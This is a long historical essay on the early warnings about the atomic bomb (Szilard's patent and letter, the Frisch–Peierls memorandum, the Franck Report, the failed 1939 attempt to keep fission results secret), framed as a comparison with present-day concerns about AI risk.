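# Early warnings about nuclear weapons, the strategists who followed, and the comparison with AI risk

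## The atomic bomb and the people who thought about it

The atomic bomb draws its energy from splitting the nuclei of uranium or plutonium atoms. The United States built the first ones during the Second World War, in the secret Manhattan Project, and dropped two of them on the Japanese cities of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. A few physicists had foreseen such a weapon years before and had approached governments about it. After the war, scientists, officials and a new profession of civilian analysts argued over how to live with the bomb. Their proposals fall into four groups: put the dangerous materials under an international authority, shield people from attack, deter attack by threatening retaliation, or agree with the adversary on limits.

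People who warn about artificial intelligence often cite this history. The journalist Dylan Matthews says in Marketplace's *What our nuclear history can teach us about AI* (2023) that leaders of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic have framed the risks of their work in nuclear terms, and that histories of the Manhattan Project have become required reading for some AI researchers. The comparison appeals partly because the people involved are in similar positions. *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* (Posner, 2026) compares the engineers now raising alarms about AI with Manhattan Project scientists who understood the risks better than anyone and felt they had no power to impose limits. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the philosopher Toby Ord gives more scholarly reasons to study the case: the builders knew in advance that the technology would matter enormously,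 historians have documented it thoroughly, and all five major powers of the war attempted to build the bomb, so their successes and mistakes can be compared. Ord adds that there is no reason to expect the next such technology to take quite the same course.

### Fission and the chain reaction

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus into lighter ones after a neutron strikes it. In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that uranium bombarded with neutrons seemed to turn into much lighter elements, which nobody expected. The American Physical Society's *December 1938* credits Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch with realizing over Christmas that the uranium nucleus had split in two. Each split releases tens of millions of times as much energy as a chemical reaction between a few atoms. It also releases two or three neutrons, which make a bomb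 possible.

A single fission releases too little energy to notice. Ord writes that a useful explosion requires scaling the process up by more than twenty orders of magnitude. A chain reaction does this by letting the neutrons from each fission cause further fissions. Let *k* be the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, so that after *n* generations a single fission has become *k*ⁿ. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. If it is exactly 1, the reaction runs steadily, as in a reactor, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows exponentially. With *k* = 2, about eighty generations are enough to split every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium, since 2⁸¹ is roughly 2.4 × 10²⁴, which is about the number of nuclei it contains. Each generation in a bomb lasts roughly a hundred-millionth of a second, so the whole process takes less than a millionth of a second, and nearly all the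 energy is released in the last few generations.

A small lump of uranium cannot sustain a chain reaction, because too many neutrons escape through its surface before they split another nucleus. The smallest amount that can sustain the reaction is called the critical mass. A bomb holds its material in a subcritical arrangement until detonation, then brings it together very fast.

For a while, whether anyone took the idea seriously depended on the estimated critical mass. The French physicist Francis Perrin published an estimate of 44 tons in May 1939, which no aircraft could have carried. In February 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees in Britain, estimated the critical mass of nearly pure uranium-235 at "something like a pound or two". Their figure was much too low (the Hiroshima bomb held 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, though Ord notes it would have worked with less), but they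 were right that a bomb could fit in an aeroplane.

The most expensive part of building the bomb was obtaining the material for it. A uranium bomb needs uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. The rest is chemically identical, so ordinary chemical processes can't separate the two. By Ord's figures, separating them took about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget. The alternative was plutonium, an artificial element that forms in a reactor and can be chemically extracted from the used uranium. Plutonium is cheaper to obtain but tends to go off prematurely, so the designers had to crush it inward with precisely shaped explosives, a method called implosion. The United States pursued both routes at once, using uranium in the Hiroshima bomb and plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb.

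### From kilotons to megatons, and from bombers to missiles

A kiloton is the energy released by a thousand tons of the explosive TNT, and a megaton is a thousand kilotons. Ord puts the Hiroshima bomb at about 13 kilotons and the Nagasaki bomb at about 21. About 70,000 people died at once at Hiroshima, and the toll reached about 140,000 within five months. This was terrible but not out of scale with the war, since the conventional air raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed about 100,000 people in a day. However, the Tokyo raid required hundreds of aircraft, while a single bomber dropped the one bomb used on Hiroshima.

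The hydrogen bomb works by fusion, the joining of light nuclei, and uses an atomic bomb as its trigger because only a fission explosion could supply the temperatures needed. The United States tested the first one, code-named Mike, in the Pacific on 1 November 1952, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. Mike yielded 10.4 megatons, about 800 times the Hiroshima bomb. It weighed 82 tons and was not a deliverable weapon, according to TIME, but deliverable hydrogen bombs followed within a few years. Designers can increase a hydrogen bomb's yield by adding more fusion fuel, which avoids the practical limit on fission bombs, where a larger yield requires keeping more material safely subcritical until use.

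A bomb 800 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima flattens buildings out to about nine times the distance, and so over about 86 times the area, because the distance at which blast destroys a building grows only with the cube root of the yield. That is still more than enough to destroy any city. The designers also could not always predict a bomb's yield. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, the Los Alamos scientists expected 5 megatons and got three times as much, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing.

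The intercontinental ballistic missile also shortened the time available to respond to an attack. A bomber needs hours to cross an ocean, and fighters can shoot it down on the way. A long-range missile leaves the atmosphere and comes down on another continent about half an hour after launch, at several kilometres a second. The Soviet Union first flew one successfully in August 1957. Ord's table gives 1959 for the United States and 1960 for the Soviet Union, which fit the missiles' entry into service better than their first flights. Arguments about shelters and air defence that made some sense against a few dozen bombers with Hiroshima-sized weapons had to be reconsidered once the attacker had missiles with megaton warheads.

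### A short chronology

- **December 1938.** Hahn and Strassmann obtain their result, and Meitner and Frisch explain it.
- **August 1939.** Albert Einstein signs a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, which the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard helped to write, about the possibility of a bomb. War begins in Europe a month later.
- **July 1941.** A British committee code-named MAUD reports that a uranium bomb is feasible.
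- **September 1942.** General Leslie Groves takes charge of the American programme, which goes on to spend over a hundred times as much in three years as in the previous three.
- **16 July 1945.** The United States tests a plutonium bomb in New Mexico. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki follow on 6 and 9 August.
- **1946.** The United States proposes international control of atomic energy at the United Nations. The Soviet Union does not accept the plan.
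- **29 August 1949.** The Soviet Union explodes its first atomic bomb, the "Joe-1" of the National Security Archive's *Newly Declassified Documents Trace Beginnings of Superpower Nuclear Arms Race* (2019). The American monopoly has lasted four years.
- **November 1952.** The United States tests the first hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union tests a bomb that draws partly on fusion in 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in 1955.
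- **August 1957.** The Soviet Union flies an intercontinental missile.
- **October 1962.** Soviet missiles in Cuba bring the two powers close to war. A treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere follows in 1963.
- **May 1972.** The United States and the Soviet Union sign two agreements in Moscow. One restricts defences against missiles, and the other freezes the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

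### The scientists, the officials and the strategists

Many of the first people to worry about the bomb were refugees from fascism. Ten physicists and four chemists who had won or would win Nobel prizes left Germany shortly after Hitler took power, as did half of the nuclear physicists in Germany whose work had been cited before 1933. Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction in London in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission. He, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, all Hungarians, warned Roosevelt with Einstein's help that a bomb might be possible, and Frisch and Peierls warned the British government. These refugees had reason to fear a German bomb, and personally knew some of the physicists who might build it.

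The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago worked on reactors and plutonium, and its scientists achieved the first engineered chain reaction on 2 December 1942, according to an article on Portside. The Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, which opened in 1943 under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, designed the bombs. The Chicago scientists had finished most of their work well before the war ended, so they had more time to think about politics than their colleagues at Los Alamos, who were working towards a test until July 1945. The physicists and chemists from these projects who took up the political questions are usually called "atomic scientists".

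The scientists had no formal say in nuclear policy. In 1941 Roosevelt reserved it for a small committee of high officials, and his science adviser Vannevar Bush told the scientists not to consider, discuss or suggest policy. Ord thinks this was a large mistake, because the officials spent little time on the subject and much of the best thinking came from the people they had excluded. The dates give his view some support. Harry Truman had his first briefing on the project on 25 April 1945, two weeks into his presidency, and PBS's *Race for the Superbomb* dates the directive to drop the bomb to 25 July, three months later. Four physicists (Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton) did sit on a panel that advised the government in 1945, but officials had invited them and chosen the questions.

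The civilian strategists came later. They were economists, political scientists, mathematicians and some physicists who, from 1945 on, studied nuclear war and how to prevent it. Many of them worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that worked mainly for the US Air Force. The best known are Bernard Brodie, Albert Wohlstetter, Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn. Unlike the atomic scientists, most of them had no part in building the bomb, and the government paid for their advice.

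The groups overlapped. John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician, worked on implosion at Los Alamos. He was a founder of game theory, the mathematics of conflict and cooperation that the strategists took up. He advised RAND, headed a committee that pressed for the intercontinental missile, and ended his career as a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, which was in charge of American nuclear weapons. Teller, a refugee, designed weapons at Los Alamos, then became the leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb and, much later, of missile defence.

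People who shared a background also disagreed. Oppenheimer and Teller had recruited for Los Alamos together, but in October 1949, after the first Soviet test, they were on opposite sides over the hydrogen bomb. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex, a US government weapons plant, the advisory committee under Oppenheimer recommended more fission bombs and declined to recommend the hydrogen bomb. Three months later, Truman ordered work on it to go ahead.

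### Four answers to the bomb

The four answers differ mainly in when each is supposed to work. International control comes first, because it aims to keep nations from building bombs at all by placing dangerous materials and plants under an international authority. Under the American proposal of 1946, the authority would have controlled the uranium mines and run the plants that can make bomb material, so a government that seized one would have revealed its intentions.

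The last category, shielding, covers any measure that reduces the damage of an attack already launched. Passive shielding, or passive defence, includes basement shelters, evacuation and dispersal (spreading people and industry out so that no small set of targets is worth attacking). Active defence means shooting down the bombers or missiles. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's official study *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (1946), which appeared less than a year after the bombings, already had sections on shelters, decentralization, civilian defence and active defence under the heading "What We Can Do About It".

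Deterrence is meant to work between those two moments, when the bombs exist and nobody has launched them. It prevents an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. A missile submarine does this because an enemy could destroy every airfield and city in the country and still face retaliation from a submarine it could not find. The idea is older than the bomb. In 1940, five years before Hiroshima, Frisch and Peierls told the British government that no shelters would be effective on a large scale and that the best reply to a German weapon was "a counter-threat with a similar bomb".

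Arms control is cooperation between adversaries to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. People easily confuse it with disarmament, which means reducing or abolishing weapons. Under the 1972 agreements, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union kept enough missiles to destroy each other and agreed only to build no more launchers and to limit their missile defences.

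The last of those promises also shows that the answers can conflict. An effective missile defence would weaken the other side's ability to retaliate, and so weaken the threat that was supposed to keep the peace. In 1972 the two governments gave up much of their potential missile defence to preserve deterrence, accepting that their cities would stay largely open to missile attack. Someone who thinks deterrence is likely to fail will consider this a very bad trade.

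### Warnings, forecasts and protests

An early warning here means a statement made before the harm occurs that says what could happen, roughly when, and what the addressee should do. The Frisch–Peierls memorandum qualifies because it described a bomb as powerful as several thousand tons of dynamite, raised the possibility that Germany already had one or soon would, and urged Britain to start production as quickly as possible.

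A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how probable it is, without any recommendation about what to do. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr made one in 1939 when he remarked that nobody could make the bomb without turning the United States "into one huge factory". Such a forecast can be checked against events. At its peak the American programme took about 0.4 per cent of the country's economic output and 0.2 per cent of its workforce, so Bohr was right that the bomb would need a great deal of industry, but he overestimated how much.

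People can protest an act or a policy without predicting anything. Meitner refused to join the Manhattan Project, according to Scientific American. *Making the H-Bomb*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that after the war many physicists left Los Alamos and refused to work on a hydrogen bomb, and that some of them thought the country didn't need one. Someone who thinks a weapon is wrong in itself can object to it whether or not it turns out to work.

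Warnings are the hardest of the three to score. A warning that people heed may prevent what it describes, and a warning that something could happen is not false just because it did not. Germany never built a working reactor, but Ord still judges that the German threat was serious, given what anyone could know at the time. Many documents also combine a warning with something else. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned Truman not to use the bomb before Japan had received full surrender terms and a chance to accept them, and asked him to weigh the danger of starting an arms race. The first request is mostly a protest and the second is a warning, so a reader can think Szilard was wrong about one and right about the other.

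## What the scientists warned of before Hiroshima

Szilard had been trying to interest governments in the bomb for more than a decade when he wrote that petition. He and others made seven main approaches to the British and American authorities between 1933 and 1945. They asked the authorities to pursue the bomb in the first three, and asked for restraint or an understanding with other countries in the last four.

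### Szilard's secret patent

In 1933 Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction, which needed an atom that gave off two neutrons when one struck it. Ord thinks Szilard saw its military use so quickly partly because he had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934. British law let an inventor assign a weapons patent to the Crown and keep it secret, and in 1936 Szilard assigned his to the Admiralty.

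Nobody had observed such a reaction. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told Katja Grace that in the patent Szilard imagined something like artificial radioactivity, in which a neutron makes an atom unstable and the atom releases another neutron or two. Szilard wanted to start his search with iridium, fifteen places from uranium in the periodic table, and some of the reactions he described would have released no energy. Wellerstein thinks that people who took Szilard for a crank in 1934 may have judged the evidence correctly.

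It is unclear what Szilard wanted the patent to do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published Grace's longer study of Szilard, and MIRI's *New report* leaves open whether he meant to hide the idea or bring it to the military's attention, but concludes that the patent did neither. Wellerstein favours the second reading. Technical and security officials had to examine a secret weapons patent, and Szilard hoped they would then fund experiments, but they didn't. The patent kept him thinking about the problem, though, so when news of fission arrived in January 1939, he saw at once that this might be the missing reaction.

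### The letter to Roosevelt

Szilard needed to know whether each fission released more than one neutron on average. He detected the extra neutrons in a small experiment, and meanwhile asked other physicists not to publish on the subject. With some evidence in hand, he persuaded Einstein to write to Roosevelt. According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, the letter was dated 2 August 1939 and was meant to alert the Americans that Germany might be working on a bomb. Throughout, Szilard wanted an Allied government to support the research.

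Wellerstein disputes the claim, made by Physics World and most popular accounts, that the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, and the early budget supports him. Roosevelt's adviser Alexander Sachs used the letter to get the president's attention, and Roosevelt authorized an Advisory Committee on Uranium to finance experiments on whether bombs or reactors were feasible in the current war. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's account of the project, records a first transfer of $6,000 from the Army and Navy, reported in February 1940. By about 1941, the Americans had concluded that reactors would probably work and that bombs were probably too difficult to justify the effort.

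Grace reaches the same conclusion about the committee in her study. According to MIRI, she found that the letter prompted the committee's creation but does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of American work. MIRI notes that nobody has independently checked the study's conclusions. Wellerstein goes further and doubts that the letter much changed the date of the bomb, because another part of the government, such as the Naval Research Laboratory, would probably have set up a similar committee. He calls this speculative and allows that the committee involved several scientists who might otherwise have been busy with other war work. Ord gives Szilard the largest role in getting the American government involved. He may well be right, but the government's involvement amounted to very little for three years.

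### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* told the British government in March 1940 that a bomb of separated uranium-235 could release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite and would probably destroy the centre of a big city. Frisch and Peierls's technical calculations for a five-kilogram bomb gave a higher figure, several thousand tons. They added that the wind would carry radioactive material that might kill people several miles away. They had no information that Germany was building such a bomb, but the relevant theory was all in print, and they thought it quite conceivable.

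In their memorandum, Frisch and Peierls set out early versions of two later doctrines. They wrote that if Germany had the bomb or would get it, no available shelters would be effective and usable on a large scale, which is the later case against relying on shelters. The best reply, they argued, would be to threaten Germany with a similar bomb, which is deterrence. They wanted Britain to start production immediately, even if it never intended to attack with the bomb, because separating enough uranium would take several months at best and a government that waited for proof of a German bomb would begin too late.

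Neither idea is fully worked out. Frisch and Peierls did not discuss whether Britain's bomb would survive a German attack, which a threat of retaliation requires. They also expected the bomb to kill so many civilians that this "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country", but did not discuss how a threat is less convincing if the government making it might not be willing to carry it out. They thought some protection was still possible, and wanted squads in lead-plated cars or aircraft to measure the radioactivity after an explosion and keep people out of the danger zone, because someone near its edge could receive a harmful dose without noticing.

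Frisch and Peierls badly underestimated the critical mass of uranium-235, the most important number in their warning. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* puts their estimate at about 600 grams and the modern value at about 46 kilograms, and attributes the error to an overestimate of how readily neutrons split uranium-235. Frisch and Peierls did name the critical size as their one uncertainty, and they proposed separating a small sample to settle it. The error, more than seventyfold, made a bomb look easier to build, which probably made their warning more persuasive than the correct figure would have.

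Frisch and Peierls gave their memorandum to Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, who sent it to Sir Henry Tizard, head of the government's committee on the science of air warfare. The Nuclear Museum's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* dates the first meeting of a new committee, soon named MAUD, to 10 April 1940. The committee agreed on a programme of research shortly afterwards.

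### The warning that helped to start the project

In its July 1941 report, the MAUD committee went further than Einstein's letter and concluded that a bomb was feasible. It judged that the United States might not find one very hard to build, though Britain would. The committee had found that fast neutrons could drive the explosion in purified uranium-235. In a bomb that relied on slow neutrons, the heat would push the uranium apart before much of it had split, a problem that Ord writes the Americans had missed for two years. The committee estimated that a plant for ten bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American plants for the uranium bomb cost more than forty times as much.

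According to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history, Bush and his colleague James Conant received a draft of the British report through their London office in July 1941, but Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American uranium committee, filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Oliphant flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He told Ernest Lawrence about the British results, and both men pressed the case in Washington. Wellerstein told Grace that the visit persuaded several important scientist-administrators, most notably Bush, who then took control of fission research away from the original committee. The Army came in to build the plants in late 1942.

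Among the early warnings, the one from Frisch and Peierls did the most to bring about the Manhattan Project. They feared that Germany would build a bomb, and the response they proposed helped lead the United States to build one. Frisch later defended the choice by saying that Britain was at war and that German scientists had very probably had the same idea. Einstein was less comfortable with his own role, and said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

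Given what anyone knew in 1940, Frisch seems to me to have the better argument. An unnecessary British programme would waste money, but having no programme might leave Hitler with the only bombs in the world. The German threat was also credible. Ord points out that Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States did on the Manhattan Project, so it could have afforded a bomb. But building a bomb carried risks that the memorandum left out. Signs of American work slightly accelerated the German effort, and the Soviet agent John Cairncross sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, around the time American scientists learned its contents.

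It is harder to defend how little anyone did to check whether Germany was building a bomb. Frisch and Peierls had suggested looking into German purchases of uranium, the Czech mines, and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented the best separation method. Yet Ord finds that Britain and the United States appear to have done very little spying on the German programme until after the Normandy landings of June 1944. Frisch and Peierls also gave no advice on what to do if there turned out to be no German bomb. By the time that proved true, the project no longer depended on the German threat. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, quotes a report that Groves prepared for Truman in April 1945: "The target is and was always expected to be Japan."

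### Bohr's proposal, and Bush and Conant's

By 1944 some of the scientists had begun to worry about a race with the Soviet Union. Niels Bohr, who had escaped from occupied Denmark, knew that the Soviets had been aware of the American project since 1942 and expected them to do everything they could to catch up. He wanted the Western allies to tell the Soviet government about the bomb before using it, and to make the Soviets partners in controlling it. He expected a dangerous arms race if they learned of the bomb only when it exploded.

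Bohr met both Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944. Churchill rejected the idea outright. Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt, but if so, Roosevelt did not stay convinced. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park and recorded in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) that the suggestion of informing the world, with a view to an international agreement, "is not accepted". They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities.

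According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, Churchill expected an Anglo-American monopoly to keep the peace after the war, and feared that Germany or Russia might otherwise win the race and use the bomb for blackmail. Whether his policy was wiser than Bohr's plan depended largely on how long a monopoly could last. Ord argues that in hindsight there was little to lose by telling the Soviets about the bomb, since their spies were already reporting on it. He leaves open whether Bohr's plan would have prevented the Cold War, and whether it was a good idea given what was known at the time.

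Bush also doubted that the monopoly would last. He met the president and Lord Cherwell, Churchill's adviser, a few days after Hyde Park. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) records that the president was "very much disturbed" about security and wanted to know whether his officials trusted Bohr and how Felix Frankfurter, the Supreme Court justice who had arranged the meeting with Bohr, knew of the project. Bush and Cherwell spoke up for Bohr. But Bush believed that Bohr wanted to use the bomb as a threat against Germany and have Britain and America control it after the war, nearly the opposite of what Bohr was proposing.

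Meanwhile, Bush and Conant were working on a similar proposal. In a memorandum of 30 September 1944 to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, they warned that the Soviet Union could have a bomb in three or four years and that enormously powerful hydrogen bombs might follow. Secrecy could not prevent this, since physicists worldwide knew the underlying science. They proposed a free exchange of scientific information through an international organization, whose inspectors would have unimpeded access to laboratories, factories and military sites in every country.

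Neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded the proposal to Roosevelt, who died the following April without having received it. When Stimson set up the Interim Committee in May 1945 to advise on the bomb and on postwar policy, Bush and Conant's view was one among several. Groves thought the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb. James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, wanted to push ahead with production and use the monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable. The committee tentatively decided to seek both nuclear superiority and political agreements with Moscow.

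### The Franck Report

At the Chicago laboratory, where work had slowed, the Nobel laureate James Franck chaired a committee of seven on the political consequences of the bomb. Eugene Rabinowitch drafted its report, dated 11 June 1945, and later credited Franck and Szilard with its emphasis on not using the bomb against Japan. The committee's members addressed the report to the government, and it reached the Interim Committee in June.

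*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) first considered how the United States might stay safe on its own. It argued that keeping the science secret would gain a few years at most, because Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940. Trying to control the world's uranium would fail too, since the Soviet Union, with a fifth of the earth's land, almost certainly had some. Building more bombs than everyone else would not prevent a sudden attack either, because a rival afraid of being outnumbered might be more tempted to strike first, and could hide bombs in American cities in advance.

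This last argument is against relying on a counter-threat, the remedy that Frisch and Peierls had proposed five years earlier. They had in mind a Britain with no bomb facing a Germany that might have one, where a counter-threat is plainly better than nothing. Franck and his colleagues were considering two armed countries, each afraid that the other would strike first, and they did not believe that fear of retaliation would prevent an attack. Without an international agreement, the only protection they could see was to disperse America's cities and industries, at enormous expense.

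The scientists argued against bombing Japan without warning whether or not international control of nuclear weapons was possible. If it was possible, a surprise attack would destroy the trust it needed, because other countries would not believe that a government that had secretly built and suddenly used such a weapon wanted to abolish it. If control was impossible, an arms race was coming, and the United States should delay its start while building up its lead. In either case, the political damage from using the first bombs might outweigh the military gain.

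In the hope that international control was possible, Franck and his colleagues proposed exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of all the United Nations. The United States would then offer to renounce the weapon if other countries joined in supervising it. The demonstration was meant to open negotiations, but they did not rule out using the bomb on Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. They suggested that control might work by rationing uranium ore to each country or by tracking every pound mined. They insisted on real inspection because no nation could risk its existence by relying on another's signed promise.

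The Franck Report also gave a reason against demonstrating the bomb, though people often remember it as a plea for a demonstration. Franck and his colleagues saw that if no international agreement was in reach, showing the bomb to the world would start the arms race just as surely as dropping it would. They said it might then be better to postpone any demonstration, unless the public would not pay for further research without one. Their advice therefore depended on a political judgement about the Soviet Union that they could not make for the government.

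The Interim Committee had asked its scientific panel of four physicists whether a harmless display might persuade Japan to surrender. The panel discussed the Franck Report in mid-June and replied that no technical demonstration was likely to end the war, according to Vaynman (2005), in *Nuclear Time Capsule*. On 21 June the committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan without warning. This position predated the Franck Report. Burr lists a memorandum of 6 June, five days before the report's date, in which the committee's secretary noted an attack "without prior warning" among the actions taken at its recent meetings.

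The panel may have been right about Japan, but the Chicago committee had recommended a demonstration mainly for its effect on Russia and on the prospects for international control. Vaynman finds that neither the panel nor the Interim Committee seriously considered the recommendations on that subject. Scientists also disagreed about the political effect. In early July Edward Teller suggested that using the bomb in war might show people how terrible it was and so improve the chances of nuclear peace. Ord suspects that both effects were real but does not claim to know which was stronger.

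### Szilard's petition

Szilard tried once more with a petition on 17 July 1945, the day after the test in New Mexico. In his first draft he had opposed any use of the bomb, but in the final version he asked only that Japan first get clear terms and a chance to surrender. The Nuclear Museum counts 69 signatures at Chicago and 67 at the Oak Ridge uranium plants in Tennessee.

Neither Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before Hiroshima. Truman later defended the bombing by saying that he had warned Japan and that Japan had failed to surrender. That sounds like what Szilard had asked for, but the Allies' Potsdam declaration in late July did not mention a new kind of weapon, and it repeated the demand for unconditional surrender. Ord concludes that Japan could not make an informed decision.

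### Why the warnings did not get through

Some of the problem began in 1941, when Bush passed on Roosevelt's decision that the scientists should stay out of policy. In Britain, by contrast, the project's scientists also advised on how to use the weapon. Ord cites Bush's diaries as evidence that one of his aims was to silence Lawrence and Compton. Both later sat on the scientific panel, but officials asked for their views only in the last weeks before the bomb was ready.

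The project was also compartmented, so each person learned only what his own job required. This kept information from officials as well as scientists. Roosevelt did not show the Hyde Park agreement to his advisers, and Truman took office without knowing that it existed. Bush thought that an exclusive partnership with Britain might damage relations with Russia, but when the president raised the subject, he couldn't say so because Cherwell was in the room. He complained afterwards, in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), that Roosevelt seemed to have only partly thought the matter through.

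In such a system, officials treated anyone who raised political worries outside the approved channels as a security problem. Bush assured Roosevelt that he had dealt properly with a group of "somewhat disgruntled" physicists who had talked to outsiders. The Interim Committee discussed "undesirable scientists" at its meeting of 31 May 1945. Physics Today reports that Groves at one point wanted to imprison Szilard as a security risk and that Stimson stopped him. Army censors inked over parts of every copy of the Franck Report, and the public could not read even an edited version until May 1946.

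But secrecy only partly explains why the warnings didn't have more effect. Einstein's letter reached the president and initially led to $6,000 in funding. Bohr put his case to both Roosevelt and Churchill. Churchill understood enough of it to reject it and preferred to keep a monopoly on the bomb, so better access to him would not have helped much.

The Interim Committee adopted part of Bohr's advice. In June 1945, at the urging of Oppenheimer and other scientists, it recommended that Truman tell the Soviets about the bomb before using it and perhaps suggest future talks. On 24 July, at Potsdam, Truman walked over to Stalin without his interpreter and mentioned a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but said nothing about talks. Stalin, who had long known about the bomb from his spies, replied that he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would use it well against Japan.

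## The attempt to keep fission research secret

Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, one of the best-guarded secrets of the war. Six years earlier, a few physicists in New York had tried to keep fission research from Germany using only letters, telegrams and the goodwill of journal editors.

The attempt relied on voluntary secrecy, in which researchers agree among themselves to hold back results. They can persuade a colleague not to publish, but they can't punish one who does, so a single refusal can make the agreement fail. Under state classification, a government decides who may know something and can prosecute people who tell anyone else.

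Szilard had wanted a voluntary agreement on secrecy since 1935. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart, describes a letter to the Oxford physicist F. A. Lindemann (later Lord Cherwell) in which Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He predicted that most people would think any action premature until it was too late to act. British physicists were unenthusiastic, partly because his patent made them suspect he wanted money.

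### Szilard's approaches to Fermi and Joliot-Curie

When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard took his worries to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi's response was "Nuts!" He doubted that fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, and thought a careful scientist should play down the possibility. Szilard thought it was more careful to assume the reaction would work and take precautions.

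On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group he believed was working on fission. He raised the danger of bombs, but made no definite request and said he might send a cable in a few weeks. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie. He mentioned his own fission research but not secrecy. No cable came, and the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. On 18 March *Nature* published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

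Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues had found the same thing independently. They estimated about two neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Teller then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's decision and asked the journal to delay publication.

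When Fermi and Szilard heard about the French paper, Fermi said there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the crucial figure, the number of neutrons per fission. He also expected Joliot-Curie to give in eventually, because the Americans would be reading French results while the French could not read theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group.

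While Pegram deliberated, Szilard's friends organized the ban. On 31 March the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Hans Halban, a friend who worked with Joliot-Curie. Under their plan, scientists would still send papers to journals, so they could later claim credit for making a discovery first, but the editors would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two leading British physicists promised support, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined the effort. Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but agreed to go along.

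### Joliot-Curie's refusal

The French replied around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. They had learned that an American news agency had reported in February that a group in Washington had seen neutrons. That group had seen only delayed neutrons, which emerge some seconds after fission and are too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard cabled to explain this, and said that the Washington group had agreed to cooperate. Joliot-Curie answered that his opinion was "to publish now". On 7 April his team sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission.

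Weart reconstructs the reasons for the refusal from the French physicists' later recollections. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His team also feared that rivals would publish first, and needed the credit to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact, particularly one that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive. The French also expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

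Ord points out that Fermi and Joliot-Curie had a conflict of interest, since both wanted to publish discoveries they had worked hard for. That is a reason to doubt their judgement, but Bohr, who was not competing to measure the neutrons released by fission, also thought the secret would get out.

After the refusal, Pegram decided secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia papers went to print. On 22 April, *Nature* published the French estimate, which was too high and made a chain reaction look easier than it was. In Britain, the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Ord dates a secret German meeting on fission to 29 April, one week after the paper, and says a secret War Office project followed immediately.

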